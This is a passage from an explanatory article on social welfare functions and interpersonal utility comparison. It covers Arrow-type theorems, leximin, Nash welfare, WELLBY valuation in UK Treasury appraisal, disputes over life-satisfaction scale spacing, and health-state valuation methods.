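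Cardinal utilities do not help. To turn Ann's 3 and 1 into 1.01 and 1, we can multiply by 0.005 and add 0.995, which is a permitted change for a cardinal scale. Bob's utilities only need multiplying by 1,000. A formula of the form au + b can always turn two numbers into any other two in the same order, because a straight line can be drawn through any two points. With cardinal utility we can compare differences, and say for example that a move from x to y matters twice as much to Ann as a move from y to z. But such comparisons need at least three outcomes, and under independence the rule can use only the utilities of the two outcomes it is ranking.

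Sen proved this version of the theorem in 1970. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) notes that it also holds for preferences over gambles, so measuring everyone's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility does not avoid Arrow's result. Giving everyone the same zero point does not avoid it either, if that zero is arbitrary and each person's unit can still be set independently.

### What each kind of comparison permits

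The possibilities change once some comparisons between people are meaningful. In the table, "strong Pareto" means the stronger Pareto principle just used, and "anonymity" means the requirement earlier called impartiality. "Minimal equity" requires that, in at least one case, helping a worse-off person and hurting a better-off one without reversing their positions does not make things worse.

| Permitted change of scale | What we can compare between people | Rule | Conditions |
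|---|---|---|---|
| A separate increasing function, or a separate au + b, for each person | Nothing | A fixed order of dictators | Strong Pareto |
| au + b, with the same a for everyone and a separate b | Gains and losses | Utilitarian sum | Strong Pareto, anonymity |
| The same increasing function for everyone | Levels | Leximin | Strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, minimal equity |
| au + b, with the same a and b for everyone | Levels, gains and losses | Utilitarian sum | Strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, continuity, at least three people |
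| au, with the same a for everyone and positive utilities | Levels, gains, losses and ratios | Sums of powers or logarithms | The same as in the row above |
| au, with a separate a for each person and positive utilities | Percentage changes | Nash welfare (the product) | Pareto, continuity, anonymity |

In 1977, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers published the theorem in the second row. To prove it, suppose Ann and Bob have utilities (7, 3) in one outcome and (4, 6) in another, so both totals are 10. Since each person's zero is arbitrary, we can subtract 4 from all of Ann's utilities and 3 from all of Bob's, which leaves (3, 0) and (0, 3). These differ only in who has the 3, so by anonymity they are equally good, and so are the original outcomes. The same method works for any two outcomes with equal totals. If the totals differ, the outcome with the larger total is better by strong Pareto.

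With more than two people, we change two people's utilities at a time. For example, (7, 3, 2) is as good as (4, 6, 2), which is as good as (4, 5, 3). The argument changes only the zero points, but it also requires a common unit because it treats 3 units for Ann as equal to 3 units for Bob.

### Leximin and its price

When only levels are comparable, a rule's ranking must stay the same if we apply the same increasing function to everyone's utility. Suppose a rule ranks (2, 8) above (1, 9), which is a modest preference for equality. An increasing function can turn the levels 1, 2, 8 and 9 into 1, 1.01, 1.02 and 1000, so the rule must also rank (1.01, 1.02) above (1, 1000). Moving from the second to the first gains Ann a hundredth of a unit and loses Bob nearly a thousand, but the sizes of gains and losses have no meaning on this scale. A rule that favors the worse-off person in one such conflict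 must therefore do so in all of them. Leximax does the opposite and always favors the better-off person, but minimal equity excludes it.

Leximin and maximin differ only when the lowest levels are tied. Maximin ranks (1, 5) and (1, 9) as equally good because their lowest levels are the same. Leximin then compares the next lowest levels and ranks (1, 9) higher, so it satisfies strong Pareto, while maximin satisfies only the weak version. Unlike leximin, maximin is continuous.

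The usual complaint, reported in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002), is that both rules let the slightest gain for the worst-off person outweigh enormous losses for everybody else. The problem remains even if we favour the worse-off person only when just two people are affected, provided we also accept strong Pareto and anonymity. Under a condition of this kind proposed by the economist Peter Hammond, a change affecting two people is never for the worse if the worse-off person gains, the better-off one loses and they keep their order. D'Aspremont shows that these three conditions together imply leximin for groups of any size.

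Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat have utilities (1, 9, 9). By Hammond's condition, raising Ann to 1.3 and lowering Bob to 3 makes the outcome no worse, and so does then raising Ann to 1.6 and lowering Cat to 3. Raising Ann from 1.6 to 2 makes it better by strong Pareto. So (2, 3, 3) is better than (1, 9, 9), even though Bob and Cat each lose six times what Ann gains. The same reasoning would favor lowering a million people from 9 to 3 to raise Ann from 1 to 2.

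### Information or ethics?

The sum and leximin both satisfy strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and minimal equity. d'Aspremont calls it "disturbing" that the whole difference between them can come from which comparisons of utility a rule may use. Not knowing whether Ann is worse off than Bob is a reason to look for better evidence, but it hardly shows that it doesn't matter whether she is.

Allowing both kinds of comparison lets us ask the ethical question directly. Robert Deschamps and Gevers showed in 1978 that with at least three people and the same four conditions, the rule must be leximin or a rule that always favours the larger total. Continuity then excludes leximin and leaves the sum. If we give up separability instead, there are intermediate rules. One, suggested by the economist Kevin Roberts, scores an outcome by

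average + α × (lowest − average),

where α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the rule ranks by the average, which for a fixed group is the same as ranking by the sum, and at 1 it is maximin. For (12, 1), the average is 6.5 and the lowest utility is 1. The outcome therefore scores higher than (5, 5) if α is below about 0.27 and lower if α is above it. Someone who thinks that both totals and the position of the worst-off matter has no reason to accept either extreme, but she has to accept that bystanders can affect the ranking.

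### A family of rules between the sum and maximin

If well-being also has a natural zero, separable rules can give extra weight to the badly off without giving them absolute priority. For positive utilities, consider

W = Σ u^(1−r)/(1−r),

where the sum runs over everyone's utility u, and r is at least 0 but not equal to 1. At r = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so one uses the sum of the natural logarithms of u instead. An extra unit for someone at level u adds approximately u^(−r) to W. In the outcome (12, 1), an extra unit for the worse-off person therefore counts the same as one for the better-off person at r = 0, 12 times as much at r = 1 and 144 times as much at r = 2.

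The next table compares two outcomes under different rules. Its fourth column gives the level that both people would need for the outcome to be exactly as good as (12, 1).

| Rule | Score of (5, 5) | Score of (12, 1) | Equal level as good as (12, 1) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0, the sum | 10 | 13 | 6.5 | (12, 1) |
| r = 0.5 | 8.94 | 8.93 | 4.98 | (5, 5), narrowly |
| r = 1, the sum of logarithms | 3.22 | 2.48 | 3.46 | (5, 5) |
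| r = 2 | −0.40 | −1.08 | 1.85 | (5, 5) |
| Maximin | 5 | 1 | 1 | (5, 5) |

As r increases, the equal level falls towards 1, the lower of the two utilities, because the worse-off person's term dominates the sum. In this sense maximin is the limit of the family. Strictly, the ranking of any two outcomes approaches leximin, because if the lowest utilities are the same in both outcomes, they cancel out and the next lowest dominate.

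Each rule also implies a measure of inequality. Average utility in (12, 1) is 6.5, but at r = 1 it would be just as good for both people to have 3.46. The loss from inequality is therefore 47 per cent of the average at r = 1, and zero at r = 0.

Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proved in 1982 that, with at least three people and positive utilities, any continuous, separable and anonymous rule must have this power form if it satisfies strong Pareto and doesn't depend on the common unit. Their theorem also allows negative values of r, which favour inequality, but the Pigou-Dalton principle for utilities excludes them. If utility instead has a natural unit but no natural zero, exponentials replace powers, and adding 100 to everyone's utility leaves the ranking unchanged.

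The parameter r expresses how much more a gain in utility should count when it goes to someone worse off, and no theorem determines its value. This extra weight is in addition to the fact that a pound usually adds more utility to a poor person's life. Some governments apply the same formula to incomes instead of utilities to derive weights for cost-benefit analysis.

### Nash welfare and the choice of a zero

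When r = 1, the function is the sum of the logarithms of utilities, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the product of utilities. Economists call this product Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash. In 1950 he proposed that two bargainers choose the outcome that maximizes it, with each person's utility measured as her gain over what she would get if they failed to agree.

We can rank outcomes by the product without measuring everyone's utility in the same unit. If we multiply all of Bob's utilities by 10, (5, 5) and (12, 1) become (5, 50) and (12, 10). The products rise from 25 and 12 to 250 and 120, so the first outcome still ranks higher. The sums change from 10 and 13 to 55 and 22, which reverses their order.

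We can derive the product in the same way as the sum, using division instead of subtraction. Take (12, 1) and (3, 4), which both have a product of 12. Dividing Ann's utilities by 3 gives (4, 1) and (1, 4), which are equally good by anonymity. But anonymity is a stronger assumption here than it was for the sum. Because Ann's and Bob's units are unrelated, treating (4, 1) and (1, 4) as equally good means assuming that quadrupling her gain matters exactly as much as quadrupling his. Someone who thinks Bob's whole gain is trivial compared with Ann's will reject this.

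Nash welfare avoids Arrow's theorem because its ranking of x and y also depends on a third outcome, at which each person's utility is set to zero. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a guide for engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources, recommends a fixed benchmark for this outcome, such as a complete loss of service.

Hall and colleagues use the example of households whose solar panels produce more electricity than the local grid can carry. An operator who knows how much each lost kilowatt harms each household can minimise the total harm. One who can tell only which household suffers most should use maximin. If the harms are unknown and differ between households, they suggest maximising the product of the amounts accepted from each. Suppose Ann's panels can supply 10 kilowatts and Bob's 6, and the grid can take 12. The product is largest if each supplies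 6, so Ann bears the whole cut of 4. Cutting each household by the same amount would leave Ann with 8 and Bob with 4. An operator who later learned the harms would have to change rules, although what Ann and Bob deserve would not have changed.

The choice of zero also matters morally. If the zero is the status quo, the product ignores how well off people already are. The product is 6 whether a rich person gains 2 units and a poor person gains 3, or the rich person gains 3 and the poor person gains 2. The product also gives no sensible ranking when someone falls below the zero. If two people each lose 5, the product is 25, the same as if each had gained 5. d'Aspremont and Gevers therefore define the rule only for outcomes in which everyone is above the zero.

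### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

Relative utilitarianism adds people's utilities even if they have no common unit to begin with. It creates one by rescaling each person's utility so that her worst available outcome gets 0 and her best gets 1, and then adds the rescaled utilities.

The totals then depend on which outcomes are available. Suppose Ann has 1 in x and 0 in y, and Bob has 0 in x and 1 in y, so the totals tie. Adding an outcome z, worth 0 to Ann and −9 to Bob, makes Bob's range 10 units wide. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, his utilities are 0.9 in x and still 1 in y, so x wins by 1.9 to 1, even though nobody prefers z to either of the others. This violates independence, and Arrow made the same objection. It also matters in practice, because anyone who controls the list of options can influence the result by adding terrible ones. d'Aspremont and Gevers think the objection loses its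 force if the list is fixed once and for all and includes the worst outcome imaginable for each person. Fixing the list prevents the manipulation, but somebody has to decide which outcomes are imaginable.

Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens introduced a weaker form of independence that the rule does satisfy. Börgers and Choo simplify their approach. They ask how a planner would trade a small chance of Ann's best outcome, in place of her worst, against the same chance of Bob's best outcome in place of his worst. They then impose a Pareto condition and three others:

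- The rate of exchange between Ann and Bob depends only on their own preferences, and not on Cat's.
- The rate does not change when people revise their opinion of an outcome that everyone regards as equivalent to some gamble over the others, both before and after the revision.
- The planner treats everyone symmetrically.

Together these conditions fix every rate at 1, which gives relative utilitarianism. The proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many outcomes as people. Börgers and Choo think this requirement is realistic for a government, since there are probably more possible income tax codes than citizens of the United States.

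They present the conditions as a description of how a planner might choose, not as a moral defence of the rule. A defence would have to explain why each person's full range of utility should count equally. If the only options are x, in which Bob misses a television programme, and y, in which Ann loses a leg, scaling both people's utilities to the same range makes the totals tie. Such scaling is a reasonable way to give people an equal say in a vote, but a poor measure of their losses.

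### A common unit from outside

In August 2026 the economist Peter Caradonna and the engineer Zachary Raines proposed another source for a common unit. Social choice theorists had usually assumed that gains could be compared, without explaining where the comparisons came from. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) sets out conditions under which a planner may treat a list of utilities as if they shared a unit.

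Their central idea is a "virtual commodity", a set of changes φₜ that one can make to any outcome in any feasible amount t. Adding none of it leaves the outcome as it was, and adding 2 units and then 3 has the same effect as adding 5. The commodity is a unit for a utility function u if

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every outcome x and feasible amount t. Adding t units of the commodity always adds t units of utility. A list of utilities is interpersonally comparable, by their definition, if a single commodity serves as the unit for everyone.

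Suppose Ann and Bob each care only about their own income. If φₜ adds £t to both incomes, it is a unit for utilities equal to income, and adding these utilities ranks outcomes by total income. If φₜ instead multiplies both incomes by eᵗ, it adds t to the logarithm of each income. The utilities are then the logarithms, and adding them ranks outcomes by the product of the incomes. Incomes of 12 and 1 rank above incomes of 5 and 5 with the first unit, but below them with the second.

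Caradonna and Raines prove that every utility function has such a unit, and that two utility functions for the same preferences share one only if they differ by a constant. They then consider a planner who has to rank outcomes for every comparable list. If her ranking satisfies independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, and uses comparisons of gains but not of levels, she must rank outcomes by the sum of utilities. This extends the 1977 theorem to a setting where the common unit is part of the construction instead of a separate assumption.

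When everyone ranks the same lotteries over sums of money, the results connect three rules. If the unit of utility is a fixed shift of probability between prizes, the rule is a weighted sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If that shift is from the lowest prize to the highest, the rule is relative utilitarianism. If the unit instead multiplies the chance of every prize except the lowest by the same factor, the rule is Nash welfare. Caradonna and Raines show that only these units and mixtures of them are possible if people's preferences are varied enough. Nash welfare and the utilitarian sum are therefore both ways of adding utilities, but in different units.

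However, the construction does not determine which unit the planner should use, and the paper says that choosing one may require further economic or ethical considerations. The paper also does not claim that comparable utilities measure how people feel. A unit that makes £1 equally valuable to a rich and a poor person satisfies its definition, although Pigou argued that the pound does more for the poor person.

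The definition can also be too permissive or too strict. The test for smooth utilities requires, apart from a technical condition, that at every outcome some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. When Ann's and Bob's incomes can vary separately, such a change always exists, so every pair of smooth, steadily rising utility functions passes, even if Ann's utility is her income and Bob's is the logarithm of his. But if three self-interested people must divide exactly £100, no change benefits all three, so no list of utilities passes.

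The choice of unit can change which of two taxes looks better. Caradonna and Raines compare two price increases that raise the same revenue from three households, one of which has twice the income of each of the others. If each household's loss is measured in money and the losses are added up, the second increase is better, with a total loss of 1.31 compared with 1.55. If the unit instead counts an equal percentage rise in any household's consumption as an equal gain, the first is better, with a loss of 0.65 compared with 0.88. They call the money-based total incoherent because its three components have no common unit. But their own unit counts an extra pound half as much for the richer household, which is a judgement about distribution.

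### Objections to relying on utilities alone

All these rules rank outcomes by utilities alone. Sen's best-known objection to this uses two stories with the same numbers. In the first, a tax lowers a rich person's utility from 10 to 8 and raises a poor person's from 4 to 7. In the second, a cheerful, healthy and rich motorcyclist rides into a ditch, which lowers his utility from 10 to 8. The accident delights a poor, sick and gloomy pedestrian who had no part in it, and raises his utility from 4 to 7.

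The total rises from 14 to 15, the product from 40 to 56 and the lowest utility from 4 to 7. By all three rules, the tax is therefore an improvement, and the accident must be one too. Sen thinks one can support the tax without thinking it good that the motorcyclist crashed.

One reply to Sen's argument is that malicious pleasure should not count. Another is that enjoying a stranger's bad luck may not make the pedestrian's life much better. Blackorby and colleagues measure well-being over a whole lifetime and include health, autonomy, accomplishment and good relationships along with pleasure. On such an account, the numbers in the two stories would probably differ. D'Aspremont observes that Sen's argument is strongest when utility simply describes pleasures or desires. But to discount the pedestrian's delight, whoever assigns the numbers has to know what it was about, and so makes the moral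 judgement that welfarism keeps out of the rule.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objects to maximising total utility by imagining a "utility monster" who gains far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. Maximising the total would then require sacrificing everyone to the monster. Friedman's hundred Americans, who have an enormous capacity for enjoying income, pose a milder form of the same problem.

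Suppose Ann and the monster both start at 5, and the monster gains 10 units for each unit Ann gives up. The sum is largest if she gives up all 5. The product is largest if she gives up 2.25, which leaves her at 2.75 and the monster at 27.5. At r = 2 she gives up about 0.8, and under leximin she gives up nothing. The example is a problem for the sum, and to a lesser degree for the product, but not for welfarism in general. Leximin has the reverse problem, because it can give all the resources to a very badly off person who hardly benefits from them.

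The philosopher Derek Parfit replied to Nozick in 1984 that we cannot really imagine a life millions of times better than that of anyone we know, so our reaction to the monster may be unreliable. This is a fair point about the extreme case, but it is less convincing when the monster gains only ten times what Ann loses.

Nozick also thought that rights "set the constraints within which a social choice is to be made" and do not belong in a ranking of outcomes. A welfarist can accept part of this by first removing the outcomes that violate someone's rights and then ranking the rest by utility. Rights would then take precedence over any amount of well-being, which many welfarists would not accept.

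John Rawls, whose theory inspired maximin, compared people by their share of "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities and income, rather than by their utilities. He thought that people are responsible for their own aims and that a just society need not measure how satisfied they are. Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. For example, a disabled person may need more income than others to travel to work. Sen proposed comparing what people are able to do and be.

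Blackorby and colleagues argue against replacing well-being with opportunities. They say that parents give their children opportunities too, but what parents care about is how their children's lives go. The analogy is weaker for a government, because its citizens may not want it to decide what counts as a good life for them.

A rule must still be chosen when utilities are replaced with another measure. d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that Sen's framework works with any numerical indicator of how people fare, such as life expectancy or an index of opportunities. Life expectancy has a common unit and a natural zero, so the theorems allow the sum, the product and leximin. One health programme might give two groups life expectancies of 70 years each, and another might give them 85 and 57. The second has the larger sum, 142 compared with 140, but the product and leximin rank the first higher.

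## Life satisfaction scores as a measure of welfare

The theorems so far take each person's utility as given, but the UK Treasury gets its utility numbers from a survey. Since 2011 the Office for National Statistics has asked people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). *What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) reports that almost 90 per cent of OECD governments now ask such a question. Officials treat the answers as a measure of well-being and add them up.

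### The wellbeing-year

A wellbeing-year, or WELLBY, is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000 for testing how robust a result is.

The guidance gives the example of a policy that raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years. If 1,000 people take part, the policy produces 0.2 × 2 × 1,000 = 400 wellbeing-years, worth £5.2 million at the central value. Discounting the second year at 1.5 per cent, the rate in the 2021 guidance, lowers this to £5.16 million. If the policy costs £4.5 million, it is worthwhile at the central value but not at the low value, which gives a discounted benefit of £3.97 million.

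This is a utilitarian sum, so the total would be the same if 100 participants gained two points each and the other 900 gained nothing. It also doesn't depend on whether the people who gain started at 2 or at 8.

The £13,000 is the midpoint of two estimates. The lower one is based on the value of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a measure used in health policy. A QALY is a year in full health, or a longer period in worse health that is equally valuable, and the Treasury valued it at £70,158 in 2019 prices. People without health problems report a life satisfaction of about 8 on average, and the Treasury assumed that a life at 1 is no better than being dead. A QALY is then worth seven points, so each point is worth £10,023. The choice of 1 is a judgement. A small British study put the point of indifference at about 2, which would raise the value of a point to £11,693.

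The higher estimate comes from the effect of income on life satisfaction. The Treasury assumed that satisfaction rises by 1.96 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of income. At average earnings of £30,673, an extra pound therefore adds 1.96/30,673 points, so a whole point is worth £15,649. This result is very sensitive to the 1.96. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) found a coefficient of only 0.40 in a regression on American data in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, which would make a point worth about £76,000. However, their regression doesn't isolate the causal effect of income, which the Treasury's method requires.

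The 2021 guidance was still in force in mid-2026. *The Green Book (2026)*, HM Treasury's main appraisal manual, defines the wellbeing-year and refers readers to the separate wellbeing guidance for its value. In June 2026 a member of Parliament asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance. In her answer, in Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), she cited the 2021 text and announced no replacement.

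Officials have to adjust the £13,000 for inflation and for growth in real income per head. They adjust for income growth because a pound adds less satisfaction as people get richer, so it takes more pounds to match one point of life satisfaction. The Centre for Economic Performance at the London School of Economics puts the adjusted value at £15,920 in 2024 prices.

### What a point has to mean

Adding up points requires two assumptions, and the Treasury acknowledges both. The steps on the scale must be equal, so that going from 3 to 4 adds as much well-being as going from 7 to 8. A point must also represent the same amount of well-being for everybody.

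Suppose Ann and Bob always fare equally well. If Bob doesn't like to boast and always answers two points lower than Ann, only the zero point of his scale shifts, which doesn't affect which option has the larger sum. But if he avoids extreme answers, and his score changes by half a point whenever Ann's changes by a whole point, the same improvement counts half as much when he receives it. This matters little in a large trial if people like Bob are equally common in every group that officials compare. But if older people tend to use a narrower range of scores, programmes for older people will look less effective than they are.

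Layard and Oparina defend both assumptions. When researchers ask people the question twice, the two answers differ by similar amounts at every point on the scale, which suggests that the points are evenly spaced. They also argue that scores must be comparable between people to a considerable degree, because otherwise they would not correlate substantially with people's circumstances and behaviour. This is a good argument against the view that scores cannot be compared at all, but the correlations could still hold if one of Bob's points were worth two of Ann's.

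### How fast an extra pound loses value

If the scores are cardinal, economists can measure the diminishing marginal utility that Pigou had to assume. Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell did this in 2008 with six surveys of happiness and life satisfaction, together covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They treated the reported score as utility and fitted a curve to how it rises with income, allowing for other differences between people. The curve has the same power form as the social welfare functions in the previous section, with income y in place of utility and ρ in place of r, so an extra pound adds approximately y^(−ρ) to utility. A ρ of 1 again gives the logarithm.

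Their combined estimate of ρ was 1.26, and the six separate estimates ranged only from 1.19 to 1.34. If ρ is 1.26, an extra pound is worth 42 per cent as much to someone after their income doubles as it was before. The Treasury uses 1.3 when it adjusts the value of a wellbeing-year for economic growth, and attributes that figure to a review of international evidence.

The six surveys agree closely, so the result is probably not an accident of one country or sample. But a shared distortion in how people use the scale would affect all six. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell checked whether true utility rises faster than the reported score towards the top of the scale. They found some sign of this, but correcting for it lowered the estimate only to 1.24.

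### Relabelling the scale

In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that such findings depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose half the people in one town answer 5 and half answer 7, while in another town half answer 3 and half answer 8. The first town has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. But the step from 7 to 8 may be as large as three of the others. If so, the 8 becomes a 10, and the second town has the higher average, 6.5 to 6. As with the recoded health grades, the answers stay in the same order.

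Bond and Lang showed that some relabelling of this kind can reverse almost any finding from such scales. The exceptions are cases where one group has at least as large a share of people above every cut-off. In the example, the first town has more people above 4 but fewer above 7, so a relabelling can reverse the ranking.

Relabelling can even remove diminishing marginal utility. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, a suitable exponential of the scores rises linearly with income, so every extra pound adds the same amount to the new score. With the Treasury's coefficient of 1.96, each step on the new scale would be about 1.67 times as large as the one below. Going from 9 to 10 would add almost 100 times as much well-being as going from 0 to 1. The survey answers alone cannot rule out this scale, so defenders of the usual scoring need other evidence about the spacing.

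In 2022 Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald reported that people who were less satisfied with their jobs or homes were more likely to leave them later, and that the relationship was close to a straight line. A one-point drop in satisfaction therefore predicted a similar rise in departures anywhere on the scale. This is strong evidence that the scores carry information beyond their order. It supports the claim that the points on the scale are equally spaced less directly, because the tendency to leave may not rise in a straight line with unhappiness.

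Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people about the spacing. In April 2026 they surveyed 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States, who first answered the life satisfaction question and then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. The sliders started in random positions so as not to suggest equal gaps. Kaiser and Lepinteur summarised each person's answer with

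C = (standard deviation of the gaps)/(largest possible standard deviation),

which is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. The average was 0.17 among respondents who passed their checks, after adjustments for effort and for people who had meant to space the sliders equally. About 36 per cent had meant to do so. Other methods gave averages between 0.12 and 0.24. One of these compared people's ratings of their own height with their height in centimetres.

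The relabelling that removes diminishing marginal utility has a C of about 0.41, far from what most people reported. But 0.17 isn't negligible, because a scale on which half the steps are three times as large as the other half has the same C. If everyone used the same scale of this kind, a gain of 0.2 points, which the Treasury values at £2,600 a year, would really be worth £1,300 among the small steps and £3,900 among the large ones. The errors should partly cancel out, because Kaiser and Lepinteur found that people's uneven gaps follow no common pattern. Age, income and other personal characteristics explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in C. However, their sliders could not detect whether one person's whole scale is stretched compared with another's, which is the kind of difference that would give Ann and Bob different units.

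They then applied relabellings to 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers on well-being. Some relabelling could reverse the sign of about 60 per cent of the estimates, but only 25 per cent if C had to stay within the average range they had measured. Within that range, the estimates that supported the papers' conclusions almost never changed sign if they were significant at the 5 per cent level. So Bond and Lang were right that relabelling can reverse findings in principle, but most well-supported findings about what makes lives better or worse still hold.

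Findings about the size of a difference are less secure. In the American data, someone on the median income of $54,000 would need an extra $226,000 a year to offset the effect of unemployment on life evaluation. Under relabellings with a C of up to 0.20, that figure ranges from $186,000 to $312,000. The Treasury's higher estimate for the wellbeing-year also relies on the relationship between satisfaction and income, so it is subject to the same uncertainty.

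### Should a point count more at the bottom?

Even if the steps are equal, a prioritarian would give more weight to a point gained by someone with a low score. Layard and Oparina asked 2,068 British adults about this in August 2025. They set the importance of raising someone from 2 to 3 at 100 and asked respondents to rate each higher step. The median answers fell steadily, to 80 for the step from 4 to 5, 50 for the step from 8 to 9, and 49 for the last step.

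These weights could change a decision. Suppose one programme gives 1,000 people at 8 an extra 0.2 points each, and another gives 1,000 people at 4 an extra 0.15. The Treasury's method ranks the first higher, by 200 points to 150. With the median weights, the second ranks higher, because 150 × 80 is 12,000 and 200 × 50 is 10,000.

In the power formula from the previous section, the answers correspond to an r of 0.48, so the public's social welfare function is close to the sum of the square roots of people's scores. But 21 per cent of respondents said that the questions made no sense at all to them, and their answers implied an r of about −0.1, compared with 0.61 for those who found the questions completely clear.

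People show a much stronger preference for helping those at the bottom when they choose between gambles. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), participants chose between distributions of life satisfaction without knowing their own place in them, much like Harsanyi's impartial observer. Layard and Oparina compare this study with their own survey by setting the value of a rise from 2 to 4 at 100. A rise from 8 to 10 is then worth between 2 and about 13 in the study with gambles, depending on how the answers are combined, but more than 50 in the survey. Someone who dislikes risk will avoid a distribution in which she might end up at the bottom, even if she doesn't object to inequality itself.

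The direct question has a similar problem, because Layard and Oparina told respondents to use their own understanding of each level. A respondent who rates the last step at 49 may think it adds as much well-being as the step from 2 to 3 but matters half as much. Or she may think it adds only half as much well-being, in which case she could be a strict utilitarian. Blackorby and colleagues found the same difficulty in Fleming's theorem, where the scale of well-being could not be distinguished from the weight given to it. On either interpretation, the median respondent disagrees with the Treasury's practice of valuing every point equally.

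### Gambles, years and people in health economics

Health economists usually ask people to make a choice rather than give a score. They set full health at 1 and death at 0, then look for the value of an illness between the two.

The standard gamble applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's method to health. A person chooses between living with an illness for some number of years and a treatment that will either restore her to full health for the same number of years or kill her at once. The chance of success at which she is indifferent between the two is the value of living with the illness. The time trade-off uses years instead of chances, and the person trade-off uses numbers of people.

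These methods can give different values even if the person answers every question carefully and consistently. Suppose Ann's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from living n years in full health is √n, because later years add less for her than earlier ones. Living with a certain illness reduces this utility by a fifth. She also thinks saving a person's life matters equally whether or not they have the illness.

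| Method | Ann's answer | Value of the illness | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | Ten years with the illness are as good as an 80 per cent chance of ten healthy years | 0.80 | Her choices satisfy the axioms for gambles |
| Time trade-off | Ten years with the illness are as good as 6.4 healthy years | 0.64 | Every healthy year adds the same amount |
| Person trade-off | Saving five people with the illness is as good as saving five healthy people | 1.00 | Value adds up across people, and only health affects her answer |

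The 6.4 comes from solving √x = 0.8√10. The time trade-off counts Ann's lower regard for later years as part of the burden of the illness, even though she thinks the illness is no worse than she did when considering gambles. The Treasury values a QALY at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, as Lord Livermore (2025) confirmed in *Cost Benefit Analysis*, a written answer to Parliament. The gap between 0.80 and 0.64 would therefore change the value of curing Ann by £11,200 a year.

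Both methods also have problems in practice. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* (2013) notes that people have trouble with probabilities and systematically violate the theory behind the standard gamble. People who dislike gambling with their lives also demand a high chance of success before they will accept the treatment, which tends to raise the values the standard gamble produces. The time trade-off is easier to answer, but its results depend on details of the question. Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013), in *Time trade-off*, concluded that researchers use so many versions of the method that the resulting values aren't comparable.

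The versions differ partly because some people consider certain illnesses worse than death, which the simple question can't express. For these illnesses, researchers add ten healthy years before the illness (*Developing the EQ-5D-5L Value Set for Uganda Using the 'Lite' Protocol*, 2021). If seven healthy years are as good as ten healthy years followed by ten years of illness, the illness has a value of −0.3. Janssen, Oppe and colleagues used this method in *Introducing the composite time trade-off* (2013) and obtained average values from 121 people that ranged from 0.946 for slight problems with walking to −0.104 for severe problems in almost every part of life.

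Researchers can also add the healthy years after the illness rather than before it. *Time to tweak the TTO* (Versteegh, Attema and colleagues, 2013) compared the two versions and found that the same illnesses received lower values when the healthy years came afterwards, and that the difference grew when the periods were longer. The values therefore depend on the order of the years as well as on the illness.

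A common scale from death to full health also doesn't show that people's gains are comparable. It counts the difference between death and full health equally for everyone, much as relative utilitarianism gives everyone the same range from worst to best. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) explains that QALY values are averages from surveys of representative samples. Averaging gives each respondent an equal say about how bad an illness is. This is reasonable for a public health service, but it is as much a choice about fairness as a measurement.

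### Adaptation

Most people in a representative sample have to imagine the illnesses they value, whereas people answer the life satisfaction question about their own lives. Imagined and reported effects of an illness can differ widely because people adapt. Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee followed people who became disabled and estimated in 2008 that 30 to 50 per cent of the initial loss of life satisfaction faded, depending on the severity of the disability.

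Adaptation greatly affects the number of wellbeing-years. Suppose an accident lowers Bob's life satisfaction from 8 to 5, and it recovers to 6.5 after a year. Over ten years he loses 3 + 9 × 1.5 = 16.5 wellbeing-years, worth £214,500 before discounting. Without adaptation he would have lost 30, worth £390,000. Preventing such accidents therefore seems much less valuable if officials use data from people who have been disabled for years than if they ask people who have just become disabled.

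Whether the lower figure is right depends on why Bob's answers recovered. He may have found new work and friends, in which case his life has improved. He may instead have started to compare himself with other disabled people, so that a 6.5 now describes a life he would once have rated 5. In that case, subtracting his earlier score from his later one mixes two different scales.

Amartya Sen's more basic objection is that people who live with lasting poverty or oppression may learn to want only what they can get, and so report being satisfied with very little. Their scores may describe their feelings accurately without showing how well their lives are going. Adding up satisfaction scores would then direct help away from people who have given up hope of anything better. The objection is weaker for someone who, like Pigou, thinks that well-being consists entirely of states of mind, but even on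 that view, a person's overall judgment of her life may differ from how she feels from day to day.

One can look for hidden losses by asking Bob how many years of life he would give up to be cured. If he reports an 8 again but would still give up two years out of ten, his score seems to leave out something that matters to him. But he may also be overestimating how much a cure would help. The Treasury recommends life satisfaction data for cases where people mispredict how much a change will affect them, and a patient imagining health can make that mistake just like a healthy person imagining illness.

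## Income weights in government cost-benefit analysis

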